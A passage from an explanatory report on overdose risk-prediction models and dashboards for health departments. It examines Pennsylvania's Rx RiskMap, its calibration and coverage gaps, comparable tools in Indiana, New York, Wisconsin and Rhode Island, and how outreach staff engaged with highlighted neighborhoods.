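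Officials also have to defend their decisions. If a department moves a van because of 14 ambulance calls on one street, it can show people the calls, but if it relies on a risk score, it has to vouch for the model. The officials in Pennsylvania doubted that the score would be easier to explain than the data behind it.

Models are also hard to keep up to date. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that the usual cycle of collecting data, building a model and validating it may be too slow for a crisis like this one. Health departments could build or adjust models with their own data, but the data differ so much between departments that it would be hard to check whether those models worked. They suggest that AI might be more useful for helping officials combine local data on a map, without making any prediction.

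A department with limited money might therefore do better to spend it on sharing data than on a risk score. If it had a score, it would still look at it, but it would treat a high score as a reason to call an outreach worker who knows the area, and the worker's answer could change the plan.

People who favor prediction can reply that someone still has to decide how much weight to give each of the ten datasets. A model applies the same weights every time, while a tired official may focus mostly on last week's worst death. Sharing data also helps only if people look at them.

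### A dashboard without a risk score

Indiana has tried something close to what the Pennsylvania officials asked for. Its overdose fatality review teams bring together people from public health, law enforcement, emergency services and other organizations. At a typical two-hour meeting, a team reviews the lives of two or three people who died of overdoses, looks for moments when someone could have helped, and recommends changes. Researchers and the state government gave the teams a dashboard that showed local data but no risk score.

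The dashboard links state records for every overdose death since 2015 and shows five kinds of contact people had in the year before they died: emergency department visits, ambulance calls, prescriptions for controlled drugs, jail bookings and prison releases. For each kind, teams can see what share of the people who died had that contact, and what share of everyone with that contact died of an overdose within a year. Most of the data update every week or two, and teams can compare their county with the state.

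Knowing how many of the people who died had used a service helps with different decisions than knowing how likely its users are to die. In one county, 73% of people who died of an overdose had visited an emergency department in the previous year, so a program there could have reached many of them. In another example, 992 of every 100,000 jail bookings were followed by a fatal overdose within a year, about twice the state rate of 469. A program at the jail might reach fewer of the people who later die, but more of those it reached would be at high risk.

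Salvi, Holladay and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Population Data Use in Overdose Fatality Reviews*, watched 26 meetings of teams from 11 counties between November 2024 and September 2025. Two members of each team had been invited to a two-day training. The teams discussed 48 overdose deaths, and contacts of the five kinds came up 124 times. The teams used the dashboard on 10 of those occasions, all in two meetings. The researchers counted the other 114 as missed opportunities.

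Teams used the data only ten times. In two cases someone just read out a figure, and in four the team used local knowledge to explain the numbers. One team saw that people leaving prison died at a higher rate in its county than in the state, and attributed this to problems such as a lack of housing and suspended driver's licenses. In the other four cases the data led to a recommendation. For example, after seeing that a high share of the people who had died had been booked into jail, one team recommended teaching people in jail that their tolerance for drugs would be lower when they got out.

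In interviews, seven team members gave several reasons why teams so rarely looked at the figures. Some felt they already knew the risks. A police social worker said the team often hears of people who die within a day of leaving jail, and does not need a statistic to know that it happens. Others pointed out that the figures hardly change from month to month. Rates confused members of rural teams, since a county of 15,000 people with eight deaths has a rate of 53 per 100,000. One urban member found the county figures too broad for meetings about particular groups or places, such as overdoses in motels. Teams also lost trained staff and had little time left after discussing the cases.

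Most of the Indiana teams did not look at the shared data in meetings, even though the data were local, current and linked across agencies, and included people who had never had an opioid prescription. This weakens the case that better shared data are the answer. But relying on local knowledge alone also has risks. One team discussed someone who had been in jail during the year before death, and talked mainly about the person's childhood and history of addiction. Nobody looked up the county's death rate after jail, which was about twice the state's.

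The count of 114 may exaggerate the problem, though. A team that has already seen the emergency department figure has little reason to look it up again for the next case. The researchers also did not observe how people used the dashboard outside meetings. One team member described using it to decide which recommendations to pursue first. The police social worker had met resistance to putting naloxone and drug test strips in a lobby, and finally had a statistic to support the idea. The Pennsylvania officials similarly wanted evidence from Rx RiskMap to persuade other people.

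A county dashboard in New York State seems to have done better, although the evidence is weaker. A local committee on substance use in rural Cayuga County helped design it, using police reports of suspected overdoses. It has a hotspot map and the locations of free naloxone and treatment services, but no risk score. *Data Dashboard Acceptability, Use, and Perceived Effectiveness in Disseminating Local Overdose Data* (He, Salvage and Noel, 2025) reports a survey of 61 people who lived or worked in the area, 46 of whom (75%) said they used the dashboard to inform decisions.

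The number of respondents who said they used the dashboard for decisions probably overstates how much it affected those decisions. Only 42 of the 61 respondents had opened it before they took the survey, so at least four of those who said they used it for decisions had not. The respondents were also volunteers, and fewer than half worked in mental health or substance use. They gave the highest ratings to the locations of treatment services and naloxone, followed by overdose trends.

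### Other interviews with health officials

Few researchers have asked health department staff what they think of overdose predictions. *Designing a Substance Misuse Data Dashboard for Overdose Fatality Review Teams* (2026), the study most similar to the Pennsylvania one, describes a prototype dashboard from Wisconsin with two risk tools. One used ambulance and census data to predict which census tracts had a higher risk of overdoses, and the other estimated a patient's risk of returning to the hospital or dying within 30 days. The researchers showed a video of the dashboard to people who lead overdose fatality reviews in the state, then interviewed seven of them. The reaction to the predictions was warmer than in the Pennsylvania study. The interviewees singled out the two risk tools as the most useful, and five thought the dashboard's tools would be especially valuable for outreach.

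So local officials don't always prefer data without predictions, but the Wisconsin leaders shared some of the Pennsylvania officials' worries. Five of the seven had concerns about how accurate and current the data were, and one pointed out that the dashboard covered only people who had been to a hospital. The leaders had also seen only invented patient records, which the researchers generated with the language model GPT-4 and other software. In a survey about whether they would adopt the dashboard, six people gave an average score of 4.07 out of 5. The Indiana teams' experience suggests that such answers are a poor guide to what people do once they have a dashboard in their meetings.

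Health officials have more experience with infectious disease models. In *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, Crouch, Allen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 staff from three state and six local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. All had some experience with models or forecasts, and the researchers belong to a center that the CDC funds to build such tools, so the interviewees were unlikely to be hostile to models. Even so, some distrusted them, partly because COVID-19 predictions had been inaccurate or inconsistent.

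Staff in small counties had too few cases to work with, a problem that also limits overdose forecasts. Modelers can combine a small county's data with data from other counties, but the result may no longer describe that county. Local knowledge has an advantage here because an outreach worker who hears that a dealer has started selling fentanyl does not need a large sample.

Staff also wanted models to include only measures their departments could take. For example, a forecast of what masks would achieve doesn't help a department that is not allowed to require them. One state official worried about tools that do too much and give users too little access to their inner workings. "I don't want tools that reduce our capacity," the official said.

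In the interviews, local departments also said they struggled to get data about their own areas from the state, while state departments said the data were available to anyone who followed the procedures. Some departments could not share counts below 11, which may be most of the counts in a small county. Crouch and colleagues think the rules for sharing data may be a bigger obstacle than the models. A department that gives up on a risk score in favor of better local data could therefore spend years trying to get the data.

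Developers are deploying overdose prediction tools without waiting for more interviews. *Ethical challenges and opportunities for integrating predictive analytics in community-based overdose prevention* (Allen, Urmanche and colleagues, 2026) reports that community services have begun to use machine-learned predictions to decide where help goes. *Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers* examined how harm reduction organizations in Rhode Island used such predictions. *Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality* (2025) describes a dashboard of projected overdose deaths that its developers were deploying with 15 state health departments. Usability testing was still to come before a wider release.

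Crouch and colleagues suggest that officials would be more likely to trust models built and tested with data from their own area. They also recommend involving health departments in the design. The officials in Pennsylvania first saw Rx RiskMap when it was finished, so they could say that it left out people it should have included but could do little to change it.

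## Does the score match the local epidemic?

The Pennsylvania officials' main complaint about Rx RiskMap was that its prescription data left out the people they most wanted to reach. Comparing each ZIP area's score with the deaths that followed there would have settled much of the argument, but Sivaraman and colleagues did not do this. Parts of the complaint can still be tested against the figures they give for the model and against studies of similar models elsewhere.

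### How the Pennsylvania model works

The model's developers linked Pennsylvania residents' PDMP records from February 2018 to September 2021 with records of unintentional overdose deaths. For each person, they chose a random date, looked at prescriptions from the six months before it, and checked whether the person died of an overdose in the six months after.

They began with 222 variables describing things such as the type and dose of opioid, the days' supply, overlapping prescriptions, cash payments, and the person's prescribers and pharmacies. They kept the 20 that contributed most to the predictions of larger models. After comparing several methods, they chose XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, because it predicted best and ran efficiently.

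Sivaraman and colleagues report that the model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the C-statistic) of 0.861 on the validation data. This means the model gave a person who died a higher score than one who did not about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It did about as well on people whose records came from the state's new PDMP data vendor, none of whom had been in the earlier data.

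The model's scores also tracked death rates better than the two measures Pennsylvania's PDMP was using, which were opioid dose and days of overlapping prescriptions for opioids and benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Xanax). *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* cites a finding that similar rule-based criteria, from the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, missed 70% of the beneficiaries who overdosed. Officials who reject the score and go back to watching opioid doses would probably have a worse guide to risk among people with prescriptions.

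Even among the 1% of people with the highest scores, fewer than one in 100 died of an overdose within six months.

### Good rankings with wrong totals

The death rate was very different in the two groups of people the developers used:

| | People | Deaths within six months | Deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development (training and testing) | 3,020,748 | 3,737 | 12.4 |
| Validation | 2,237,701 | 879 | 3.9 |

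The death rate in the validation group was less than a third of the rate in the development group. If the model had predicted 12.4 deaths per 10,000 there too, it would have predicted about 2,768 deaths, but 879 people died.

An AUROC of 0.861 does not rule out an error of this size, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by three would not change the order, so the AUROC would stay the same. Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely the predicted number of deaths matches the actual number. Sivaraman and colleagues report the AUROC and the death rate at each level of risk, but do not compare predicted deaths with actual ones.

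The gap doesn't show that the model overpredicted threefold, because the people in the validation group may have had safer prescriptions, in which case the model would have given them lower scores. Their death records or follow-up may also have been less complete. A falling death rate is an unlikely explanation, since overdose deaths rose nationally during those years. Sivaraman and colleagues don't explain the gap, so a department should ask about it before treating a score of 12 as 12 expected deaths per 10,000 patients.

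How much this matters depends on the decision. If every score is three times too high, the ZIP areas are still in the right order, so a department choosing the top five would choose the same five. But a department that sends an extra outreach shift to any area scoring above 15 would send far too many. Analysts could correct a uniform error by multiplying all the scores by the ratio of actual to predicted deaths. In the example, that ratio is 879/2,768, or about 0.32.

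Errors that differ between places are worse, and AUROC can miss these too. Suppose two ZIP areas each have 10,000 patients with the same mix of scores, but the street supply in area B is twice as deadly for everyone:

| Patients in each area | Score | Deaths in area A | Deaths in area B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 at low risk | 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 at high risk | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| **All 10,000** | **6.8 (average)** | **6.8** | **13.6** |

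The model ranks patients by risk about equally well in A, in B and in the two combined, with an AUROC of about 0.82 in each case. But the map would shade both areas the same color, although B has twice as many deaths. A health department needs a model that ranks areas correctly, and a model can do this poorly even if it ranks patients well, which is what the developers tested.

A health department could look for such errors by comparing each area's total predicted deaths with the number of patients who died there. This would be difficult in small areas. If a county has ten deaths among its patients in six months, chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about three, so analysts could notice a threefold error but would struggle to detect one of 20%.

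### People who are not in the data

The officials' strongest objection was about people with no prescriptions at all. Consider two ZIP areas that each have 5,000 patients in the PDMP and an average score of 10, so the model expects five deaths in each. Suppose the model is exactly right about the patients, but the areas differ in how many other residents use street drugs:

| | ZIP area 1 | ZIP area 2 |
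|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths among people with prescriptions | 5 | 5 |
| Deaths among people with none | 2 | 15 |
| **All overdose deaths** | **7** | **20** |

A department that divided 100 naloxone kits in proportion to the scores would send 50 to each area. If it divided them in proportion to deaths, it would send 26 to the first and 74 to the second. Improving how the model handles prescriptions would not fix this, because it already predicts the patients' deaths perfectly.

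A ranking of areas can be right even when the data leave people out, as long as the missing share of deaths is the same everywhere. If deaths outside the data were always twice the deaths inside it, an area with five deaths among its patients would have 15 in all and an area with ten would have 30, so the order would be right. The ranking can go wrong when the missing share varies, as in the example, where people without prescriptions account for 29% of deaths in the first area and 75% in the second.

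Supporters of the score can reasonably point to research, cited by Sivaraman and colleagues, in which risk factors from prescription data correlated well with overdose deaths, including deaths that prescription drugs did not cause. Someone who used to get painkillers from several doctors and now buys fentanyl may have a prescription history that indicates a high risk of overdose.

But this research can't cover residents who have never had a prescription recorded, or whose last one was too long ago to count. The score could still work for whole areas if places with riskier prescriptions also tend to have more deaths among these residents. The developers have already linked the state's death records to the PDMP, so they could check by calculating, for each ZIP area, what share of the people who died had no prescription in the previous six months. If that share is similar across the state, the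 officials' objection is much weaker, but if it varies as much as in the example, the map is a poor guide to where to send naloxone.

Lo-Ciganic, Donohue and colleagues argue that health data "incompletely capture" the social risk factors for overdose, so they built a model that combined Medicaid claims with human services and criminal justice data. It covered 237,259 people on Medicaid in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and 239 of its 290 possible predictors came from the claims. The added records give more information about each person, such as contact with the courts, but the model still leaves out anyone who isn't on Medicaid.

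Wastewater testing includes people whom medical records miss. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* describes it as a passive, anonymous indicator of local drug consumption. An expert interviewed in the article thought the most promising uses of data involved populations and the drug supply rather than predictions for individual patients. Wastewater would show that people in an area are using fentanyl, but not who they are or how many use it alone.

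### Which overdoses the model predicts

Even if a model includes the right people, it may predict the wrong event. Sivaraman and colleagues describe the Pennsylvania model's outcome as fatal opioid overdose in one passage and fatal overdose in another, so it isn't clear whether a death from methamphetamine alone would count. This matters because the officials said their work had shifted toward stimulants.

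The best evidence on stimulants comes from Srivastava, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant Overdose Prediction Model for Medicaid-Insured Persons*. They used Medicaid data from across the country to predict who would go to a hospital or emergency department for a stimulant overdose in the next calendar year. They fitted the models to data from 2016 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020. To check calibration, they sorted people into ten groups by predicted risk and found good agreement between predicted and actual overdoses.

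Of the 78,795 people with stimulant overdoses, 63,704 (81%) had no opioid recorded. The true share without opioids may be lower, since a hospital can't record fentanyl it did not test for. The researchers fitted separate models for cocaine and for other stimulants such as methamphetamine, each with and without opioids.

In the model for methamphetamine and similar drugs without opioids, the researchers calculated hazard ratios, which compare the overdose rates of people who differ in one respect but are otherwise alike in the model. Some of the ratios were:

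| Risk factor in the previous year | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Opioid prescription | 1.06 |
| Stimulant prescription | 1.88 |
| Outpatient diagnosis of an alcohol disorder | 1.87 |
| Inpatient diagnosis of ADHD | 2.94 |

People with an opioid prescription were only 6% more likely to have one of these overdoses than similar people without a prescription. The local opioid dispensing rate made no detectable difference. The Pennsylvania model is built around opioid prescriptions and does not use stimulant prescriptions, although the PDMP records them.

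This supports the officials, but it doesn't prove that the Pennsylvania model would do badly on stimulant deaths. The hazard ratio for opioids is adjusted for diagnoses and other prescriptions, so opioid prescriptions might predict more on their own. The study also counted overdoses treated in hospitals, not deaths.

The type of overdose also affects what a department should do. Stimulants can kill by causing a heart attack, an irregular heartbeat or a stroke, but naloxone reverses only the effects of opioids. Srivastava and colleagues suggest contingency management, in which people earn rewards for healthy behavior, alongside naloxone and fentanyl test strips in case the drug supply contains opioids.

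Nonfatal overdoses may follow yet another pattern. *Identification of factors associated with opioid-related and hepatitis C virus-related hospitalisations* found that opioid hospitalizations in South Carolina fell by 1.0% a year from 2016 to 2021, even though overdose deaths rose sharply across the country after January 2020. A department could forecast hospitalizations accurately and still miss a rise in deaths.

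Sivaraman and colleagues accept that a model of nonfatal overdoses, or of a different group such as people who use fentanyl, might serve officials better. They suggest that developers show officials how several possible models would perform before choosing one.

### An old model in a changing epidemic

Sivaraman and colleagues write that prescription opioids were a primary driver of overdose deaths when the developers built the model. But they also report just over 17,000 US deaths from prescription opioids in 2021, about a sixth of total overdose deaths at the peak a year later. Prescription opioids already accounted for a minority of overdose deaths by the end of the period the data cover.

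The epidemic has changed further since then. The provisional CDC count of overdose deaths for 2025 is about 35% below the 2022 peak. According to Srivastava and colleagues, about 26% of overdose deaths in 2022 involved cocaine and 33% involved other stimulants, with some involving both. By then, deaths involving methamphetamine had risen fivefold since 2015, and deaths involving cocaine threefold. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* reports that more than half of US overdoses in 2024 still involved opioids.

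National figures can't show whether an old map has become inaccurate. If deaths halved everywhere, an old model's scores would be twice as high as they should be but still in the right order. If deaths halved in one county and rose in the next, the order could be wrong too. The officials never saw how accurate the model was after such changes, because all the scores on their map came from the period the developers used to build the model.

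Studies elsewhere suggest that the age of the data alone may do less harm than expected. The Rhode Island model, trained on pre-pandemic data, did no worse once the pandemic began. To test the effect of old data directly, the South Carolina researchers predicted 2021 opioid hospitalizations in each ZIP area, first with data through 2020 and then with data only through 2019. Median accuracy, measured by how closely predicted counts agreed with actual ones, was 80.4% with the newer data and similar with the older data.

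An old model can score well partly because hospitalizations tend to recur in the same places, so it can pick out areas that have had problems for years. The researchers found that adding income, insurance and other community data to past hospitalizations improved the predictions only slightly. The test is much weaker evidence of whether the model can find a place where fentanyl has just entered the cocaine supply.

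Developers can retrain a model on newer data, but they have to wait for follow-up and death records. Suppose that in January 2027 analysts wanted to update a model that predicts death within six months. They would need people with six months of follow-up and the death records for that period. By the earlier figures, about 83% of death records in the national database are ready after another 26 weeks. The newest people they could use would therefore have starting dates around January 2026, with prescriptions from the second half of 2025. State records may be ready sooner, but the analysts would still have to wait six months to learn who died.

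Retraining also helps only when the data contain some sign of the change. Sivaraman and colleagues give the example of growing prescription stimulant use, which a new version of the model could include because the PDMP already records these drugs. If dealers start mixing a new sedative into fentanyl, pharmacy records will not show it. The first signs will probably come from ambulance crews, drug testing or people who use drugs.

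### Moving a score to another place

Sivaraman and colleagues assigned each patient's score to the ZIP area where the patient lived. Outreach workers also need to know where people overdose, which may be a motel or a parking lot across town. A neighborhood where people come to buy and use drugs could have many overdoses and a low score, because the people who overdose there live somewhere else.

The developers also linked hospital, emergency department and ambulance data to the prescription records, but only by county of residence. This gives every ZIP area in a county the same values, so the linked data can't help a county health department choose between neighborhoods.

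A health department that uses county scores can miss real differences between communities. In *Identification of factors associated with opioid-related and hepatitis C virus-related hospitalisations*, the median agreement between a ZIP area's rate of opioid hospitalizations and its county's rate was 75.3% in 2021. The study aimed to decide where to send mobile clinics. Because these clinics can spend three months at one site, quarterly forecasts would have suited them best, but they were less accurate than annual forecasts.

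Moving a model to another state is a harder test, and there is some evidence on it from patient scores. The Medicaid model that Allen and Cerdá discuss used data from 958,278 patients in Pennsylvania and 391,959 in Arizona. It ranked patients well in both states. Its developers reported these results for the patients in its high-risk groups:

| | Pennsylvania, 2017–18 | Arizona, 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|
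| Share of patients in high-risk groups | 22.4% | 10% |
| Share of overdoses in the next three months among them | 73% | 55% |
| Overdose rate, from lowest to highest of these groups | 0.38% to 4.08% | 0.19% to 1.97% |

The model identified far more overdoses in Arizona than a random choice of 10% of patients would have. But it identified a smaller share than in Pennsylvania, partly because it put fewer people in the high-risk groups. The overdose rates in those groups were also about half as high. An Arizona official who assumed that a high-risk label meant the same as in Pennsylvania would have overestimated the danger to each patient with that label and missed 45% of the overdoses.

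Srivastava and colleagues found that people on Medicaid in the Northeast overdosed on methamphetamine and similar drugs, without opioids, at about a third of the rate of otherwise similar people in the West. A model fitted only to northeastern data would predict far too few of these overdoses in the West unless analysts adjusted it, and it might also put weight on the wrong risk factors.

A department that adopts a model built elsewhere can start by running it on local past data to see how many later deaths would have occurred in the areas it ranked highest. The department could run the same test on a ranking by past deaths and on its outreach workers' own list of high-risk areas. It could then adjust the predicted totals to local death rates, but this only matters if it plans to use a threshold or divide supplies by expected deaths.

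## What outreach staff did when they were given predictions

The Pennsylvania officials saw scores for past months. The Rhode Island researchers gave current predictions to staff at three harm reduction organizations, not at a health department, and recorded how those staff used them between November 2021 and August 2024. State health department staff helped run the project, but the two main studies of how people used the predictions don't cover how state officials divided money or naloxone.

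The team that built the tool carried out both studies. In the first, they held focus groups with outreach staff about six months after the launch. In the second, they tracked which neighborhoods staff clicked on in an online map.

### The map and the training

The dashboard was a map of the state's 809 neighborhoods. In about half of the 39 cities and towns, chosen at random, it highlighted the neighborhoods that the model prioritized. It showed the other towns with cross-hatching and no predictions. Users who clicked on a neighborhood saw census figures such as unemployment and rent burden, along with the places with the most foot traffic, based on cell phone data.

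The Pennsylvania officials had wanted to compare an area with the rest of its county, and the Rhode Island dashboard allowed a similar comparison. *PROVIDENT Web Tool User Guide* (Krieger, Reichley and Basta, 2023) gives the example of a neighborhood with 11% unemployment, compared with 6% in its city, Cranston, and 4% in the state. Users saw whether a neighborhood was on the list, but not its risk score. They therefore didn't have to wonder why a score was not falling, but they also couldn't tell when a neighborhood had just missed the cut-off.

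The dashboard also had two forms for recording local knowledge. In one, staff described what a neighborhood had and what made outreach there difficult. In the other, they planned their next six months of work there. Krieger and colleagues told staff that there were no wrong answers and that a goal could be as small as checking out a new area. Staff could fill in the forms for any neighborhood, with or without a prediction.

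Training began with the Data Academy, about ten hours of workshops on topics such as counts, rates and how to read a map. Yedinak and colleagues consider numeracy, the ability to understand numbers and act on them, a core skill for anyone who uses a dashboard. For PROVIDENT they added a workshop on how forecasting works. The user guide compares the tool to a weather forecast. The comparison is easy to grasp but may raise the wrong expectations, because people can see the next day whether it rained, while most prioritized neighborhoods will have no overdose death in six months even if the model is accurate.

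The researchers paid each organization $200 an hour, up to $10,000 a year, for the time its staff spent in workshops and follow-up sessions, and gave out iPads for use in the field. They asked each organization to log in and complete at least one neighborhood assessment every six months, while the 2023 guide asked users to log in every month. So some of the use they measured happened because they had asked for it. A health department that adopted such a tool might see less use unless it had its own money for training.

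### Keeping the map from the police

Everyone who used the dashboard had to sign an agreement not to share its information with law enforcement. Its map marked neighborhoods where people were likely to die of overdoses and the places where people gathered in them, and the researchers worried that police might use it for profiling or to decide where to patrol. The prioritized neighborhoods also tended to be poorer and to have fewer White residents, so extra policing would have fallen mostly on people whom police already stop and arrest more often. More policing could also have hurt outreach, as the police command post in East Harlem did.

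The agreement works only if people keep it, and it covers only those who have a login. The researchers plan a public version of the dashboard that needs no login, so police could open it too. That version would need another safeguard, such as leaving out the foot traffic or showing larger areas.

Other places could not copy the agreement. In Cayuga County, New York, the data come from police. He and colleagues describe how the city police, the sheriff's office and the state police report the time and location of each suspected overdose they respond to, the person's age and gender, and the suspected drug. Police also sit on Indiana's overdose review teams. A health department in that position can still limit what police do with a forecast, but it can't keep them from knowing where overdoses happen.

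### What staff said after six months

*Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers* reports on three focus groups held between April and June 2022, one at each organization. The 15 participants were outreach workers, case managers and program coordinators or managers. They received $50 each and talked for about an hour. The researchers recorded and transcribed the sessions, so the quotations are more reliable than the notes from Pennsylvania. But two PROVIDENT team members whom the participants already knew led the discussions, which may have made it harder to criticize the tool.

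Much of the discussion was about shortages of staff and equipment. One participant said that staff start with two roles and have four by the end of the year. Others asked for more computers and staff. A fourth organization had already left the project because it needed its people for other services.

The work also wears outreach workers down, because they get to know their clients and some of those clients die. One participant said, "I get traumatized working with these clients." Another said that staff had to be all right themselves before they could do the job as their employers wanted. Someone who has just lost a client may have little energy for new software.

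Staff were already collecting a lot of data for funders. They had to ask clients about their drug use, injecting and housing, and sometimes about sex work, which is hard to bring up on a street with other people around. Clients were often wary, and staff might spend weeks building trust before they got honest answers. Staff sent in a report of numbers each month, and one participant regretted how much of what had happened was missing from it. The dashboard's forms let staff record some of what the reports missed, but also added to their paperwork.

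The three groups used maps differently. Their comments are easy to misread because staff had two kinds of map: the PROVIDENT dashboard and the state health department's monthly hotspot map, which shows the five cities and towns with the most nonfatal overdoses.

The first group was the most doubtful. One participant with long experience in the field thought a map would "probably be helpful for other people." Another said the health department's hotspot maps did not change where the team went: "we still go to the same places." Maps of whole towns are of little use to a team that already works in those towns, so the comment doesn't prove that the team would ignore a forecast for a particular neighborhood.

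People in the second group used the dashboard the most. Before going somewhere unfamiliar, one participant used it to find the five places in the neighborhood with the most foot traffic. That information was useful, but a department could provide it without any predictions. Another participant said that information from people on the street was the most valuable, and that seeing the same places on a map was "confirmatory." Staff may find confirmation reassuring or use it to defend a decision, but it does not help them find new places to go.

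The second group also gave the only clear example of a prediction that seemed to come true. After a meeting at the health department, staff noticed that a community that did not usually have many overdoses had reached the threshold for concern, and the dashboard had already highlighted the specific area. They took this as a sign that the tool worked, and it may have done more to build trust than any capture rate could. It is weak evidence, though, because the model highlights at least one neighborhood in every town with predictions, and people tend to remember the ones that come true.

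In the third group, one participant looked at hotspot maps after outreach to see whether it was working, and was delighted when the hotspots shrank. But overdoses can fall for many reasons other than outreach, including chance.

These views come from early in the project and from people who chose to take part. Four of the ten staff members the researchers first invited declined. The focus groups describe the tool before the researchers made most of their improvements, which were to make the dashboard work better on phones and tablets, let colleagues share forms, shorten the workshops and help with data entry.

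### How hidden predictions reveal the effect of a label

Staff may click on highlighted neighborhoods because of the highlighting or because they were already interested in those places. The trial offered a way to separate the two explanations, because the model made predictions for every town but the dashboard hid them in the control towns. Clicks on the neighborhoods that the model listed in control towns give an estimate of how much attention listed neighborhoods would have received without highlighting.

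Skinner, Neill and colleagues, in *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention* (2025), compared engagement with shown and hidden neighborhoods over five prediction periods from November 2021 to July 2024. They counted a neighborhood as engaged if any user clicked on it during the period. The adjusted ratio accounts for differences between the two groups in earlier predictions and clicks, nonfatal overdoses, race and ethnicity, poverty, unemployment and rent burden.

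| Period | Prioritized and shown: clicked on | Prioritized but hidden: clicked on | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Nov 2021–Jun 2022) | 91.6% (87 of 95) | 52.2% (35 of 67) | 1.67 (1.31–2.14) |
| 2 (Jun–Nov 2022) | 28.7% (27 of 94) | 10.3% (7 of 68) | 2.20 (1.00–4.86) |
| 3 (Nov 2022–Jul 2023) | 61.1% (58 of 95) | 43.3% (29 of 67) | 1.29 (0.93–1.78) |
| 4 (Jul–Dec 2023) | 54.2% (52 of 96) | 22.7% (15 of 66) | 2.41 (1.50–3.86) |
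| 5 (Dec 2023–Jul 2024) | 31.5% (29 of 92) | 32.9% (23 of 70) | 0.97 (0.67–1.42) |

A ratio of 1.67 means staff were 67% more likely to click on a prioritized neighborhood when they could see its label. If the interval includes 1, the data are also consistent with no effect. On this measure, the label had a clear effect in the first and fourth periods, a borderline effect in the second, and an uncertain effect in the third. There was no sign of an effect in the fifth.

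### Whether staff already favored those neighborhoods

The hidden predictions can also help answer the objection that outreach workers already know where the risk is. If they do, they should click more on the neighborhoods the model prioritized, even when they can't see which ones those are.

Testing this requires comparing the prioritized neighborhoods with all the others in the same towns. Skinner and colleagues split the others into those that had previously been on the list and those that never had. But they divided the number of neighborhoods clicked on in each group by the total number in both groups, so neither percentage is the share of its own group that staff clicked on. Adding the two percentages gives the share for all neighborhoods off the list. In the fourth period, for example, staff clicked on 11 previously prioritized and 44 never-prioritized neighborhoods in the control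 towns, or 55 of the 244 that were off the list (22.5%).

| Period | Control towns: prioritized (hidden) | Control towns: not prioritized | Towns with predictions: not prioritized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.2% | 33.3% | 39.9% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 43.3% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 32.9% | 40.4% | 32.4% |

In the first period, staff favored the prioritized neighborhoods whose status was hidden from them, clicking on 52% of these and 33% of the rest. They may have recognized places with many overdoses, or looked at busy city neighborhoods, which the model also tends to choose. The difference then shrank and had disappeared by the fourth period.

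Skinner and colleagues describe clicks in the control towns as roughly even, and say they would expect this when users can't see the labels. But even without labels, workers who knew where people were dying could have clicked on those neighborhoods more often.

The even spread of clicks in the later periods is poor evidence that staff had little idea which neighborhoods were at high risk, because people don't need to look up places they know, such as a corner they visit every week. One focus group participant used the dashboard mainly for unfamiliar areas.

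The last column of the table suggests that the highlighting moved staff's attention toward some neighborhoods and away from others. From the second period on, staff clicked less on unhighlighted neighborhoods in towns with predictions than on neighborhoods off the list in control towns (9.9% versus 22.5% in the fourth period). Total attention was no higher in the towns with predictions, where staff clicked on 18.4% of all neighborhoods, compared with 22.6% in the control towns.

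Comparison with control towns makes the effect of the labels look stronger than the first table suggests. In the third period, staff in towns with predictions clicked on prioritized neighborhoods 2.8 times as often as on the rest, while staff in control towns did so 1.2 times as often. The ratio between these figures is about 2.35. The paper includes a second, unlabeled set of ratios whose unadjusted values match this calculation. After adjustment, the ratio is 2.20 (interval 1.46 to 3.31) for the third period, 4.81 (2.63 to 8.79) for the fourth, and still only 1.13 (0.73 to 1.74) for the fifth.

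More than half of Rhode Island's overdose deaths happen in neighborhoods that are not on the list. Labels on the map draw attention to the listed neighborhoods and away from others, which is useful if the list is good. But if staff read an unlabeled area as "safe", they could miss a neighborhood that needs them.

### From clicks to outreach

It isn't clear why the labels stopped mattering in the fifth period. Skinner and colleagues suggest that some staff were still looking at neighborhoods that had been on the list before. That can explain only a small part of the change. Of the 132 unhighlighted neighborhoods that staff clicked on in towns with predictions, 21 had been on the list before. In the control towns, where no one had ever seen a label, the number was nearly as high, at 19 of 97.

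A few people may have been browsing widely. The study had only 36 users, and a neighborhood counted as engaged after a single click, so one person could have added dozens of neighborhoods in an afternoon. New staff also clicked on neighborhoods during training, as the user guide has trainees select Cranston and then click on a neighborhood there.

Use fell after the launch, but not steadily. Staff clicked on 45% of neighborhoods in the first period, then 8%, 33%, 20% and 35% in the next four. The periods ranged from about five to eight and a half months, and the two shortest had the lowest figures, probably in part because staff had less time to click. The researchers left out the last five weeks of the trial, when there was little activity.

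The intervals may also be too narrow, because the researchers randomly assigned only 39 towns, not individual neighborhoods. Assigning a large city puts many neighborhoods in the same group, and staff may be interested in that city for reasons unrelated to the predictions. The paper does not describe an adjustment for this, although it warns that city neighborhoods may be more likely both to make the list and to attract clicks.

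The biggest limitation is that the click data don't show whether staff visited a neighborhood, and they don't include outreach hours, van routes or naloxone. Over the five periods, staff clicked on 630 neighborhoods but submitted an assessment or plan for only 84 of them, about 13%. This exceeded the researchers' minimum of one assessment every six months from each of three organizations, or about 15 in total. But it left most of the state without any written local knowledge, and even a submitted plan doesn't prove that anyone went.

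These results are still better evidence about behavior than the Pennsylvania interviews. They suggest that outreach staff will look at what a model recommends, at least for a while. But an organization might look at every highlighted neighborhood and then send its van to the usual places, and its click data would be the same as if it had followed the recommendations.

### Staff and money to act on a prediction

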